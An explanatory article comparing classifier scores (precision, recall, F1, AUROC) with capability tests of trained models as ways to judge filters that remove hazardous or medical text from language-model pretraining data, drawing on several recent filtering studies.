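# Judging filters for hazardous training data: classifier scores versus the capabilities of the trained models

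## What a hazard filter is and the two ways to score it

A large language model picks up most of what it knows during pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training. The developer gathers a huge collection of text, mostly web pages, and repeatedly adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. Even research projects need a lot of text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), one of the most detailed public studies of filtering, used about 500 billion tokens from 410 million documents, then another 50 billion in a shorter final stage. Nobody reads such a collection before a model trains on it. Such collections include papers on how viruses become more transmissible, and the worry is that a model trained on them could help someone with only basic technical training build a weapon.

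Most safeguards against this come after pretraining. Developers train the finished model to refuse certain requests, or they try "unlearning", which is further training meant to erase a subject the model already knows. Users can get around refusals with cleverly worded prompts (jailbreaks), and a few hundred steps of extra training are usually enough to restore unlearned knowledge. If the developer has published the model's weights, anyone can do that training, and the developer can't recall the copies. Filtering the pretraining data is meant to keep the model from learning the material in the first place. EleutherAI reasons, in the blog post accompanying its paper *Deep Ignorance*, that even a fully jailbroken model is of little use to an attacker if it never learned the dangerous material. Several large developers have said that they filter their pretraining data for safety, but according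 to *Deep Ignorance*, as of 2025 none had published precise details of what it removed, how, how much, or how it judged the result.

A hazard filter is a rule or classifier that removes hazardous text from training data. It scores each document and drops those that score above a threshold. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* has two stages. Documents that contain at least two terms from a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms go on to a small text classifier, which estimates the probability that each document is hazardous. The researchers set a very low threshold of 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the documents in the final stage of training. A threshold of 0.5 removed 2%. Other filters work on smaller units. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filters out individual tokens and leaves the rest of the document in place.

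### Scoring the filter on documents

The obvious way to judge a filter is to run it on documents for which somebody already knows the right answer, and count its mistakes. Any score of this kind is a document-level metric (the name stays the same when the filter sorts tokens). Suppose a test set of 10,000 documents holds 100 hazardous ones, and the filter flags 200 documents in all:

| | Flagged | Kept | Total |
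|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 110 | 9,790 | 9,900 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous, here 90 of 200, or 45%. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.60 here. Accuracy, the share of all documents classified correctly, would be a poor guide, because this filter scores 98.8% and a filter that never flags anything would score 99%. Precision is low because hazardous documents are rare. The filter wrongly flags only about 1% of the harmless documents, but there are so many of them that the false alarms outnumber the correct flags.

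Those numbers are close to real ones. The *Deep Ignorance* blocklist, tested by itself, had a precision of 44% and a recall of 98%, for an F1 of 0.61. O'Brien and colleagues chose this balance because they preferred losing some harmless text to letting hazardous text through. F1 gives both mistakes the same weight and does not account for what either does to a model. Missing a hazardous document lowers the score by a different amount than wrongly flagging a harmless one only because a miss also means one fewer correctly flagged document.

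### Scoring the filter on models

The alternative is to train a model on the filtered text and test its capabilities. These measurements, called model-level metrics, require two groups of tests. The forget domain is whatever the filter should prevent the model from learning, and the retain domain is whatever it should leave intact. Rathi and Radford describe the goal as a model whose retain capabilities are nearly normal and whose forget capabilities are as poor as possible. The retain tests are necessary because a filter that removed all text would look perfect on the forget tests alone.

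The baseline is a model trained on unfiltered data. EleutherAI kept the model size and all training settings the same across its runs so that it could attribute differences in capability to the data.

A cheap thing to measure on the trained model is held-out loss. The researcher takes text that the model did not train on, and averages the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

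$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

A token to which the model assigned a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token to which it assigned one twentieth adds 3.00. Higher loss therefore means that the model predicts the text less well. If loss rises by 0.1, the geometric average of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct tokens falls by about 10%. A good hazard filter raises the loss on forget-domain text and leaves the loss on retain-domain text almost unchanged.

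Researchers can also ask the model questions. The most common set is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Experts wrote its four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, and the answers are precursors, neighbours or components of truly hazardous knowledge. The published version has 3,668 questions, all public.

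Pretraining a full-size model for every filter under consideration is too expensive. Researchers usually do a proxy run instead, in which they train a small model on the filtered data and use its results to estimate how the filter would affect a large one. Many also use a proxy domain, a harmless subject that stands in for the hazardous one. Rathi and Radford, for example, filtered out medicine and tried to keep biology, because they lacked the means to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities.

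### From a label to a capability

A hazard filter removes documents from the training data to limit what the trained model can do. People label example documents, the filter flags documents that resemble the hazardous examples, the model trains on the rest, and a user gets the model to do something with what it learned. A document-level metric measures only how well the filter's flags match the labels. Using that metric to judge the model assumes that the other steps work as intended, and there are at least four known ways they can fail.

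Labelling at this scale is expensive, so much of it is automatic, and some of the labels are wrong. Rathi and Radford derived their token labels from the internal activations of another language model, and their best classifier still disagreed with 11% of them. They did not want full agreement, because they knew the labels were wrong in systematic ways and hoped the classifier would learn to be more accurate than its examples. That hope is reasonable, but it makes the score hard to interpret, because a classifier that corrects a bad label is marked wrong. Still, when they flipped some of their classifier's decisions at random and trained models on the result, even a small increase in errors made a good filter much less effective, though it had little effect on a filter that was already bad.

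A filter may be tested on one kind of text and used on others. The expert-labelled documents in *Deep Ignorance* are almost all scientific papers, while a pretraining collection also holds news stories, lecture transcripts and exam questions. To cover more kinds of text, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers in those other forms, and they added about 75,000 web documents with labels from a larger model. With the web documents in the test set, the blocklist's precision fell from 58% to 44%, and its recall stayed at 98%. How much hazardous web text the blocklist misses remains unknown, because the blocklist had already picked out the added web documents, and the test therefore left out hazardous web pages without the listed terms. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, suspect that a similar shift in the kind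 of text explains why one of their filters failed in training, although it used the classifier that ranked first on their test documents.

**Knowledge repeated in surviving text.** Recall is measured over documents, and the same fact can appear in many of them. If a fact appears in 50 documents and a filter has 98% recall, one copy survives on average, and the chance that at least one survives is about 64% if the misses are independent. The surviving copy can be in a document about another subject. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early language model that learned some basic French from English training documents containing occasional French phrases.

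*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a few missed documents matter by training a small model of 64 million parameters on short stories in English and Spanish. It treated Spanish as the forget domain and deliberately left a varying share of the Spanish stories unfiltered, a share equal to one minus recall. The model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly once even a few Spanish stories remained. A language is easy to learn from a few examples, and a laboratory protocol may well be harder, so the steepness of the drop probably does not carry over to hazardous data. But the shape of the curve agrees with the flipped-label experiment, and it suggests that a few points of recall near the top of the scale matter far more than the same few points in the middle.

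A model may also get better at a subject by inference from related text that never mentions it. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that they train their classifier to recognise text about the forget domain, while they want to remove text that improves a model's performance there, and that the two sets only partly overlap. General material on laboratory technique could well help with a dangerous experiment, but even a classifier with perfect precision and recall would let it through, because the labels only identify text about the domain.

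O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, so what a model learns in training doesn't fully determine what it can do.

Removing harmless documents by mistake can do little damage to the trained model. The strongest filter in *Deep Ignorance* used the blocklist alone and removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents, which must have included a great many harmless ones. The model's average over four general benchmarks fell from 56.1% to 55.5%, a much smaller loss than a precision of 44% might suggest. EleutherAI came to think that filtering too little is the more common problem. However, one comparison on general benchmarks is weak evidence for a rule, and Rathi and Radford saw performance fall across the board under their most aggressive settings.

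### The case for each score, at first sight

Document-level metrics are quick and inexpensive to compute. The full labelled test set in *Deep Ignorance* has 30,330 documents, less than 0.01% of the pretraining collection, and a filter can process them almost instantly. Even building the filter and running it over all the training data took less than 1% of the computation of one training run. The run took about five days on 128 high-end processors, and the compute contract for all the project's pretraining came to $476,000. A developer can therefore try hundreds of thresholds on labelled documents but perhaps only a handful by training models. The score also doesn't depend on the size of the model trained later, so developers don't need to extrapolate it to larger models.

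There is also some evidence that a filter's classification score indicates how well it works. Rathi and Radford report that filters with higher classification scores were more effective, and they judge that recognising medical text was, at scale, generally a good stand-in for finding the text that makes a model good at medicine. This was a single project with one proxy domain, so it shows only that the two kinds of score can agree.

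The argument for model-level metrics is that they measure the trained model's hazardous capabilities, or something much closer to them than classifier scores do. A model trained on the filtered text has already encountered the repeated facts and stray passages that remain, and has had the chance to draw inferences from neighbouring subjects. Evaluators can test what it learned from all of these, which they can't do with a labelled set of documents.

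The practical drawbacks are large. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studies models trained on protein sequences instead of prose. Because pretraining is so expensive, the researchers trained each model with a single seed, the random number that sets a run's initial weights and the order of its data. They acknowledge that this makes them less confident in differences between models of different sizes. They also describe their measurements as proxies, which can show whether filtering removes a capability but not how dangerous any model is in absolute terms.

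Question benchmarks can also be too hard for small models. Rathi and Radford found that even unfiltered models below 1.8 billion parameters were too weak to give any signal on them, so they used loss for those sizes. *DETER* (2026), a study of suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining, stops at about one billion parameters and does not claim that its trends extend to larger models or to genuinely hazardous subjects. It also shows that a model-level metric is not always independent of the filter. The classifier that selected the training data also divided up some of the test text, so a kind of medical writing that it failed to recognise could be missing from both the filter's removals and the test of their effect. *DETER* uses outside collections and benchmarks as a check, but describes their coverage as incomplete.

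## Scoring a filter on labelled documents

Evaluators have to decide what counts as hazardous, find labelled examples, set some aside for testing and choose a threshold before they can compute a filter's precision or recall. The F1 score depends on these decisions as well as on the filter, so F1 scores from different projects are rarely comparable.

### Writing the definition

The published projects have mostly taken their definitions from question benchmarks. O'Brien and colleagues used performance on WMDP's biology questions as their target, rather than trying to settle which biology is too dangerous to teach. Their hazardous examples come from a collection of 24,453 papers that includes the ones the questions were based on. Rathi and Radford based their definition of medicine mostly on the topics in three sets of medical exam questions. It covers symptoms, treatments, drugs, human physiology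 and virology, and excludes public health, epidemiology, psychiatry and pregnancy.

Borrowing a definition from test questions is practical, because the filter and the later tests of the model then use the same one. But any subject that the question writers skipped counts as harmless, so letting it through doesn't lower a filter's score. Under Rathi and Radford's definition, a filter should remove an account of how a virus infects a cell and keep an account of how it spreads through a city. That line is sensible for an experiment on medicine but would need justification for a weapons filter, and O'Brien and colleagues expect such lines to leave grey areas that people can exploit.

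Chen and colleagues instead wrote out a definition of prohibited content, which they call a constitution, and prompted a language model to flag text that violated it. They later suspected that harm is too nuanced to convey well in a prompt, and that a classifier learns to recognise it better from labelled examples.

### Getting the labels

Expert labels are probably the most trustworthy, but they are expensive. The WMDP paper puts the cost of its datasets and questions at more than $200,000. Along with hazardous papers, the datasets include 66,360 harmless ones on general biology, selected by excluding any paper that contained keywords from the benchmark's biosecurity topics. This keeps hazardous papers out of the harmless set, but it also removes harmless papers that look hazardous, such as a vaccine trial that names a dangerous virus, which a filter is most likely to get wrong. Other things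 being equal, a test on this collection therefore overstates the filter's accuracy.

A language model can label far more text, in more varied forms. O'Brien and colleagues labelled their web documents with a 70-billion-parameter model, after tuning its prompt on documents that already had labels. Testing a classifier on a model's labels measures how often the two agree. If the model misses some kind of hazardous text, a classifier trained on its labels will probably miss it too, and the test will count the shared mistake as correct.

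Single tokens are harder to label because no ready-made collections of labelled tokens exist. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. They had another model describe each feature, and kept 600 whose descriptions were medical and accurate enough. A token counts as medical if it activates at least two of these features far more strongly than usual (four standard deviations above the mean). The label then spreads to neighbouring tokens that activate any of the features at all, so the whole phrase "insert the catheter" counts as medical, not just "catheter". They chose these settings mostly by inspecting the results.

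Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they generated some. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful answered WMDP questions, and its answers served as the harmful documents. The ordinary version answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark, and its answers served as the harmless ones. The best classifier reached an F1 of 0.96 on this set, and the runner-up reached 0.94. But distinguishing two kinds of exam answers is a much narrower task than sorting web pages, and differences in style between the two versions of the model may have made it easier. The team also read samples of the flagged text and found that they matched the intended harm. This checks only precision, because the samples excluded any harmful documents the filter missed.

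### Building the test set

The test documents have to be separate from the classifier's training documents, which is harder to ensure when some documents are near-copies of others. O'Brien and colleagues kept each paper and its rewritten versions on the same side of the split, because otherwise the classifier could have scored well by recognising papers it had been trained on in another form. Their test set has 19,521 harmless documents and 10,809 hazardous ones: 2,444 original papers, 7,338 rewritten versions and 1,027 web pages.

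So more than a third of the test set is hazardous, far more than in any ordinary collection of web pages. This matters because precision depends on the mix. If a share π of the documents is hazardous, and the filter flags a share r of the hazardous documents and a share f of the harmless ones, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The filter in the earlier worked example had a precision of 45% and an F1 of 0.60 on a collection where one document in a hundred was hazardous. On a test set that is half hazardous, the same filter would have a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.94. Its recall is 90% in both cases, so it carries over from the test set to the real collection more easily than precision or F1, provided the hazardous documents in the two are alike.

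The mix can also make a filter look worse than it is. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* had a precision of 44% on the full test set. Together with its recall, this means it flagged about 69% of the harmless documents there, but it flagged only 8.4% of all documents in the pretraining collection. The harmless test documents are much harder to sort than typical web pages, because many are biology papers and the web pages among them are all ones the blocklist had already flagged. The 44% therefore doesn't estimate how much of the text removed from the pretraining data was hazardous.

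Rathi and Radford, by contrast, tested their filter on the same kind of text it will sort. Their test set of 0.82 million tokens comes entirely from FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational web pages on which they trained their models. Their validation set, however, has the same mix as the filter's training documents, about three-quarters academic papers.

### Sweeping the threshold

A classifier gives each document a score, and the developer tries many thresholds on the labelled documents to see what each would flag. Lowering the threshold raises recall or leaves it unchanged, and usually lowers precision. The developer should pick the threshold on validation documents, then report results on the test set, because the best of many thresholds always looks a little too good on the documents used to find it. Other settings should be chosen the same way. O'Brien and colleagues used their validation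 set to decide how specific a blocklist term had to be, and kept only terms with at least 40% of their occurrences in hazardous papers.

Rathi and Radford set their threshold to maximise F1 on held-out web text for most of their experiments. This is a reasonable way to compare classifiers, but a developer who worries much more about missing hazardous documents than about losing harmless ones would want a lower threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common summary that needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hazardous item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. However, it averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use, so the classifier with the higher AUROC can be the worse choice if only a very low or very high threshold is acceptable.

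### Whether a better classifier makes a better filter

Rathi and Radford improved their token classifier in steps and recorded its F1 after each one. Each version is a linear rule applied to the internal activations of a base model, so most of the steps changed the base model.

| Base model | F1, validation | F1, test |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, an existing model with 395M parameters | 0.794 | 0.812 |
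| RoBERTa-style model trained on educational web pages, 65M | 0.808 | 0.834 |
| Two 61M models, one reading forwards and one backwards | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| The same, with half the training text from PubMed | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| The same, scaled up to 113M | 0.844 | 0.885 |
| The same, scaled up to 224M (final) | 0.856 | 0.894 |

Reading in both directions helps because a word like "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term, and the words that show which may come after it. Adding medical papers from PubMed raised F1 by 0.004 on the validation set and lowered it by 0.003 on the web pages, but differences that small probably mean little.

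To find out whether the gains matter for trained models, Rathi and Radford filtered the pretraining data with each of the six classifiers and trained a series of models, up to 521 million parameters, on each version. They set each classifier's threshold to flag exactly 20% of the tokens, so none could look better just by removing more text. As model size increased, the models trained on data filtered by better classifiers moved faster towards high loss on medical text and low loss on everything else. Classifiers with a higher AUROC generally had the better overall trade-off.

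The results with cheaper labels are consistent with this. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole documents or sentences, and each token inherited the label of its document or sentence. Classifiers trained on these coarse labels scored slightly lower on the token-level test and were only marginally worse as filters, though the gap in filtering grew with the size of the model trained on the filtered data.

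This is good evidence for a fairly narrow claim. The six classifiers were trained on the same labels and differ mainly in the base model, so they probably miss many of the same things, and comparing them can't show what happens when one misses a kind of text that another catches. Medical text is also very common in this collection, and the final classifier flags at least one medical token in about 77% of the documents. Text about building weapons is surely much rarer, so a developer would have fewer examples to train and test a classifier with.

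### What a few errors cost

The six classifiers cover a small range of quality. To cover a wider one, Rathi and Radford took the decisions of the final classifier and flipped a random share r of them, so that some medical tokens stayed in and some harmless ones went out. The classifier agrees with 89% of the labels, so the error rate after flipping is

$$1 - 0.89(1-r) - 0.11r$$

because a decision ends up right if it was right and stayed, or was wrong and got flipped. Flipping 5% of the decisions raises it from 11% to about 15%, and flipping half of them makes the filter a coin toss. At each noise level they trained models of up to 521 million parameters and worked out the compute slowdown, which is how many times less compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text.

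The slowdown fell as a power law in the error rate, so each doubling of the error rate divided the slowdown by the same factor. If, for illustration, that factor were four and the slowdown were 100 at an error rate of 11%, it would be 25 at 22% and about 6 at 44%. Raising the error rate from 11% to 22% would remove three-quarters of the original slowdown, and raising it from 22% to 44% would remove less than another fifth.

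Flipping produces both missed tokens and false alarms, so the experiment can't show which cause the damage. Shilov and colleagues varied only the misses in their bilingual stories and also saw a steep drop at the start, which suggests that misses cause most of the damage.

The errors in both experiments were random, but real classifiers' errors are not. Suppose the hazardous documents cover 50 topics equally and a filter has 98% recall. If it misses documents at random, about one in fifty survives on every topic. If it has a blind spot, every document on one topic survives and none on the others. Recall is the same in both cases, but with the blind spot the model can learn one topic as well as if there had been no filter, and somebody who wants to build a weapon may need only one. Average loss over the whole domain would barely reflect this. The difference is larger when the filter works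 on single tokens, because random label flips leave scattered words while a blind spot can leave entire pages. The flipped-label curve is therefore a poor guide to what a model could learn after filtering by a real classifier with the same error rate.

Another of their experiments tested something closer to systematic error. They used a weak classifier, built on a 13-million-parameter model, to label tokens, then used those labels, mistakes included, to train a classifier built on the 224-million-parameter model. The larger classifier scored higher than the weak one on the test set, so it must have corrected some of the mistakes. A document classifier trained the same way scored lower than the classifier that supplied its labels. The experiment measured only classification, so it doesn't show how much the remaining mistakes would affect a trained model.

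### Making up for a weak classifier with a low threshold

Rathi and Radford argue that even a bad classifier can be a good filter if the developer sets the threshold low enough for very high recall and trains a large enough model. Suppose a fifth of all tokens are medical, and a crude filter removes half of the collection, including 98% of the medical tokens and 38% of the harmless ones. Less than 1% of the remaining tokens are medical, and a large model learns efficiently enough to pick up most harmless subjects from the remaining text.

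They tested this by training models of up to 521 million parameters on data filtered at a range of thresholds. With more aggressive filtering, larger models got closer to the ideal of high medical loss and low loss elsewhere. But the filtering also raised loss on the retain domain at every size. The argument relies on being able to keep scaling up to offset that increase, which a developer with a fixed budget or a limited supply of text can't do.

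The experiment also doesn't fully test the claim, because it used only the paper's best classifier, at different thresholds. A weak classifier ranks tokens less well and has to discard more harmless text to reach the same recall, so it would do more damage, and the experiment did not measure how much more. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* is better evidence that a crude filter can be acceptable, because it had high recall and lowered general benchmark scores only slightly.

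Efficient learning could also make the filter less effective. A model that can learn chemistry from a reduced set of documents may be able to learn a weapons procedure from the few documents the filter missed. Rathi and Radford raise this possibility themselves, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether larger, more sample-efficient models need more extensive filtering.

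### Related text and influential text

A classifier's accuracy at recognising medical text is only a proxy for how well it finds the text that makes a model better at medicine. Rathi and Radford judge the proxy "generally well-aligned" with the real aim at scale, because filtering worked so well. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing the flagged tokens caused a compute slowdown of more than 7,000-fold. That result would be unlikely if most of the influential text had passed the filter. But it covers medicine as a whole, so a few influential passages that don't look medical could still have passed.

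Research on how models learn facts partly supports the proxy. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) compared the training text that states a fact with the text that most affects a model's prediction of it. Keyword search was better at finding text that states the fact, but that text was not necessarily the most influential. The two kinds of text overlapped more as models grew and trained on more data, which fits Rathi and Radford's remark that the proxy works "at scale".

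A model can still learn something after every direct example of it has been removed from the training data. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reviews several experiments on this. Misra and Mahowald deleted all phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a training set, and the models still handled the construction, apparently because they had seen related ones. Christoph and colleagues found that models could recall some facts whose two key terms never occurred together in the training data, and attributed this partly to transfer from related facts. However, Oba and colleagues planted invented words in the training text and found that models learned their grammar from direct examples but not from indirect ones.

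Shilov and colleagues trained one model on Wikipedia without its biology articles, and another on Wikipedia without its biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science articles. To match an unfiltered model's loss on biology, the first needed further training on 85 million tokens of biology text and the second needed 92 million. The small difference hints that neighbouring subjects contribute little to a model's performance on biology, and some of it may have come from biology articles that the classifier had put in the wrong category.

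Could a filter target influence directly? Both Chen and colleagues and Rathi and Radford suggest trying influence functions, which estimate how much a model's loss on a test example z′ would rise if a training example z had been left out:

$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

Each ∇L is the gradient of the loss on one example, which is the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises that loss fastest. The score is high when the two gradients point the same way after a correction by H, which describes how the training loss curves around the final parameters. Researchers use approximations because the formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum, which rarely happens with language models, and because H is far too large to invert exactly.

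Sindlinger and colleagues tested three approximations of influence functions on models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed all sentences with a certain grammatical feature, or all those supporting a certain fact, and retrained the model to check that it no longer learned the feature or fact. They then checked whether influence functions, applied to the original model, picked out the removed sentences. On average the high-scoring examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the feature or fact, and how often they did varied with the method and model size.

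A high-scoring sentence that doesn't contain the fact may therefore have helped the model learn it, in which case a classifier trained on related text would have missed the sentence, or the approximation may be wrong. The method also estimates the effect of leaving out only one example at a time, which is a problem for filtering. If fifty documents repeat a procedure, leaving out any one of them changes almost nothing, so each can get a low score even though together they teach the procedure. *DETER* makes the broader point that even a filter based on measured influence would only estimate what the finished model learns from the remaining text. A test set for such a filter would also need labels that mark which texts are influential. The reliable way to get those labels is to train models with and without the texts, so the document-level metric would no longer save compute.

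## Cases where the better classifier did not give the better model

Among the six classifiers that Rathi and Radford compared, those with higher scores on labelled text generally made better filters. In other experiments, the higher-scoring classifier did not make the better filter. One of these filtered out text about weapons, and another filtered out medical text. The rest come from two older kinds of filtering: quality filtering, which selects text likely to make a model more capable, and toxicity filtering, which removes insults, threats and hate speech.

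### A two-step filter for weapons text

Chen and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, wanted to keep models from learning about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried six classification methods:

- a small language model fine-tuned on labelled harmful and harmless text;
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, prompted with a written definition of prohibited content;
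- the same large model prompted with a second definition, which focused on a different aspect of these weapons;
- a comparison of two models, in which a document counts as harmful if a model specialised in harmful text predicts it much better than an ordinary model does;
- fastText, a very cheap classifier that looks at words and pairs of neighbouring words;
- a list of hazardous names, which scores each document by how densely the names occur in it.

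The team computed F1 on its synthetic exam answers for every method except the list of names, which covers only part of the harm. The prompted classifier scored highest, at 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier at 0.94. But the prompted classifier uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would have cost too much to run over an entire pretraining collection, so the team never used it as the only filter. The team scored every document with the fine-tuned classifier and compared three filters: that classifier alone, with the list of names flagging documents in parallel, and with the prompted classifier as a second step.

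Chen and colleagues then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. They used WMDP questions for the forget domain. For the retain domain they looked mainly at chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, because an overly aggressive filter did most of its damage there. They reported accuracy relative to the unfiltered model, after subtracting the 25% that a model would get by guessing:

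$$\text{relative score} = \frac{\text{accuracy with filtering} - 25\%}{\text{accuracy without filtering} - 25\%}$$

A score of 1 means the filter changed nothing, and a score of 0 means the filtered model does no better than guessing.

The fine-tuned classifier gave about the same trade-off with or without the list of names. The two-step filter was worse than both, raising the weapons score slightly above the unfiltered model's. The team therefore chose the fine-tuned classifier alone. At the selected threshold, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a relative score of 0.67, and no test of harmless abilities showed a significant drop.

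The classifier with the best F1 seems to have made the filter worse. Chen and colleagues attribute this to differences between synthetic and real documents, a plausible explanation. An exam answer probably states the hazardous fact directly in a few sentences, while a web page may contain it among pages of other material.

There are other explanations, though. The F1 scores compare the prompted classifier with the fine-tuned one, but the training runs compare the fine-tuned classifier with a combination of the two, which can behave quite differently from either one alone. The prompted classifier was too expensive to run on everything, so presumably it rechecked only the documents that the fine-tuned classifier had flagged, and the filter removed a document only if both agreed. Such a filter removes less text than the fine-tuned classifier alone would at the same threshold.

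Suppose the fine-tuned classifier catches 94% of harmful documents and wrongly flags 6% of harmless ones, the prompted classifier catches 96% and wrongly flags 4%, and their mistakes are independent. On a test set that is half harmful, their F1 scores are 0.94 and 0.96. Adding the prompted classifier as a second step, and removing only documents that both flag, catches 90% of the harmful documents and wrongly flags only 0.24% of the harmless ones. This raises the filter's F1 from 0.94 to about 0.95, but 9.8% of the harmful documents now get through instead of 6%. Lowering the first step's threshold catches only some of them, because any harmful document the prompted classifier misses still gets through. If that classifier is much worse on web pages than on exam answers, as the team suspects, most of the harmful text could get through this way.

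Removing too little text would leave the filtered model similar to the unfiltered one, but wouldn't make it better at weapons questions. The slight rise is probably noise, since the team gives an uncertainty of 0.4 percentage points for each accuracy figure for its chosen filter. That uncertainty is about 5% of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing.

To separate these explanations, it would help to measure the F1 of the complete two-step filter on labelled web pages, and to do training runs in which every filter removes the same share of the text, as in Rathi and Radford's comparison of six classifiers. Without these results, the experiment is fairly weak evidence that F1 itself is misleading, because the filter that failed is not the classifier that scored 0.96. It is better evidence that developers should test the complete filter by training on its output, since the team could not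 have predicted from the F1 scores that the second step would make things worse.

### Higher F1 on documents, better models from tokens

Rathi and Radford also trained a classifier for whole documents, using the same 224-million-parameter base model as their final token classifier. Its F1 on the test set was 0.941, against 0.894 for the token classifier. A developer choosing by F1 would therefore filter whole documents rather than tokens.

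Filtering tokens nonetheless produced better models than filtering documents. Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models on data filtered each way, at thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When the two filters raised loss on medical text equally, token filtering raised loss on biology less. At 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering produced the 7,000-fold compute slowdown, compared with only about 30-fold for document filtering.

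The test may favour the token filter, because Rathi and Radford removed unrelated tokens from the test text with the same labelling method that supplied the token classifier's training labels. But the multiple-choice results don't depend on those labels, and they agree with the test results. The token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on questions from the US medical licensing exam and the medical part of MMLU, and about equally well on the retain questions.

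The two F1 scores measure success at different tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 was prompted to label each document by whether it was "explicitly focused on medical science or research". By that standard, a page about a historical battle with one paragraph on treating wounds is harmless, so a document classifier is correct to keep it, and the model trains on the medical paragraph. Removing a correctly flagged document also removes all its harmless sentences. The document classifier flagged 18% of the collection, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were labelled medical. Most of the remaining documents still contained at least one medical token.

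The same filter can score much higher on documents than on tokens. Suppose all documents have the same length and 18% of them are labeled medical. Half of the tokens in the medical documents are medical, and so are 5% of the tokens in the others. A classifier that reproduces the document labels perfectly has an F1 of 1. Scored on tokens, it has a precision of 50%, a recall of 69% and an F1 of 0.58.

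The labels also came from different sources and had different errors, and noise in the token labels may make the token classifier look worse than it is. A fair comparison would score both filters on the same labelled tokens. The reversal is therefore a reason not to compare F1 across units, and it does not contradict the finding that better token classifiers make better token filters.

### Quality filters and human judgement

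Researchers have trained models to compare quality filters far more often than to compare hazard filters. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built *DataComp-LM*, a testbed for comparing quality filters this way, and ran 416 baseline experiments. Participants choose the training text, while the training recipe for each model size stays fixed. The main score averages rescaled accuracy across 22 tasks, with 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect answers.

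Li and colleagues tested whether people can recognise good training text by asking 16 graduate students and professors in AI to label 499 random documents as good or bad for training. Three people labelled each document, and any two of them agreed 71% of the time on average. The team then used AUROC to measure how well several filters reproduced the majority label, and trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on the text each filter selected.

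A filter called AskLLM, which asks a language model whether a document would be helpful, agreed best with the human labels, with an AUROC of about 82%. But the model trained on its selection scored about 28.5, while several fastText classifiers produced models that scored above 31. The fastText filters that produced the best and worst models agreed with the human labels equally well, at about 73%. On most individual tasks, there was no visible relationship between a filter's agreement with people and the trained model's accuracy. The relationship was weakly positive on one question-answering task and weakly negative on another.

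With about 500 documents, the gap between 82% and 73% is unlikely to be due to sampling chance. The training scores are less certain because Li and colleagues could not sufficiently study how much the scores vary between runs. Still, a positive relationship of any strength should have been visible somewhere in the results.

The human labels were uninformative partly because annotators had to predict how much a document would help a model, which nobody can tell by reading it. Their instructions also combined several criteria, including usefulness for question answering and the absence of vulgar or harmful language. Li and colleagues suspect that people choose text with too little variety. This is plausible because a document's value depends on what else is in the collection. A model may learn a lot from the first clear explanation of photosynthesis and very little from the thousandth, but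 an annotator would give both the same label.

The choice of good examples for the classifier mattered much more. In a comparison of models with about seven billion parameters, every fastText filter kept the top 10% of documents, and only the examples of good text differed. The model scored 35.7 when the examples were Wikipedia articles, an obvious choice for good writing, and 41.0 when they were answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum that explains things simply. Neither set is a more correct definition of quality, and the team learned which worked better by training models.

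Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, filtered French web pages with several classifiers and trained a one-billion-parameter model on each selection. A classifier trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic produced a more accurate model than one trained on French. The researchers had expected a classifier trained on Spanish, Italian and other relatives of French to do better than the Nordic one, but its model was slightly less accurate than the French classifier's.

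Agreement with the French classifier would have been a poor guide to model performance. The classifier trained on the relatives of French ranked the documents quite differently from the French one, with a rank correlation of 0.71, yet the models trained on their selections tied on average rank across the benchmarks. The Nordic classifier also gave such low scores that a fixed threshold of one half would have rejected nearly every document. Low scores do no harm when a filter keeps a fixed share of the top-scoring documents, because only the order matters, but they would ruin an F1 score computed at one half.

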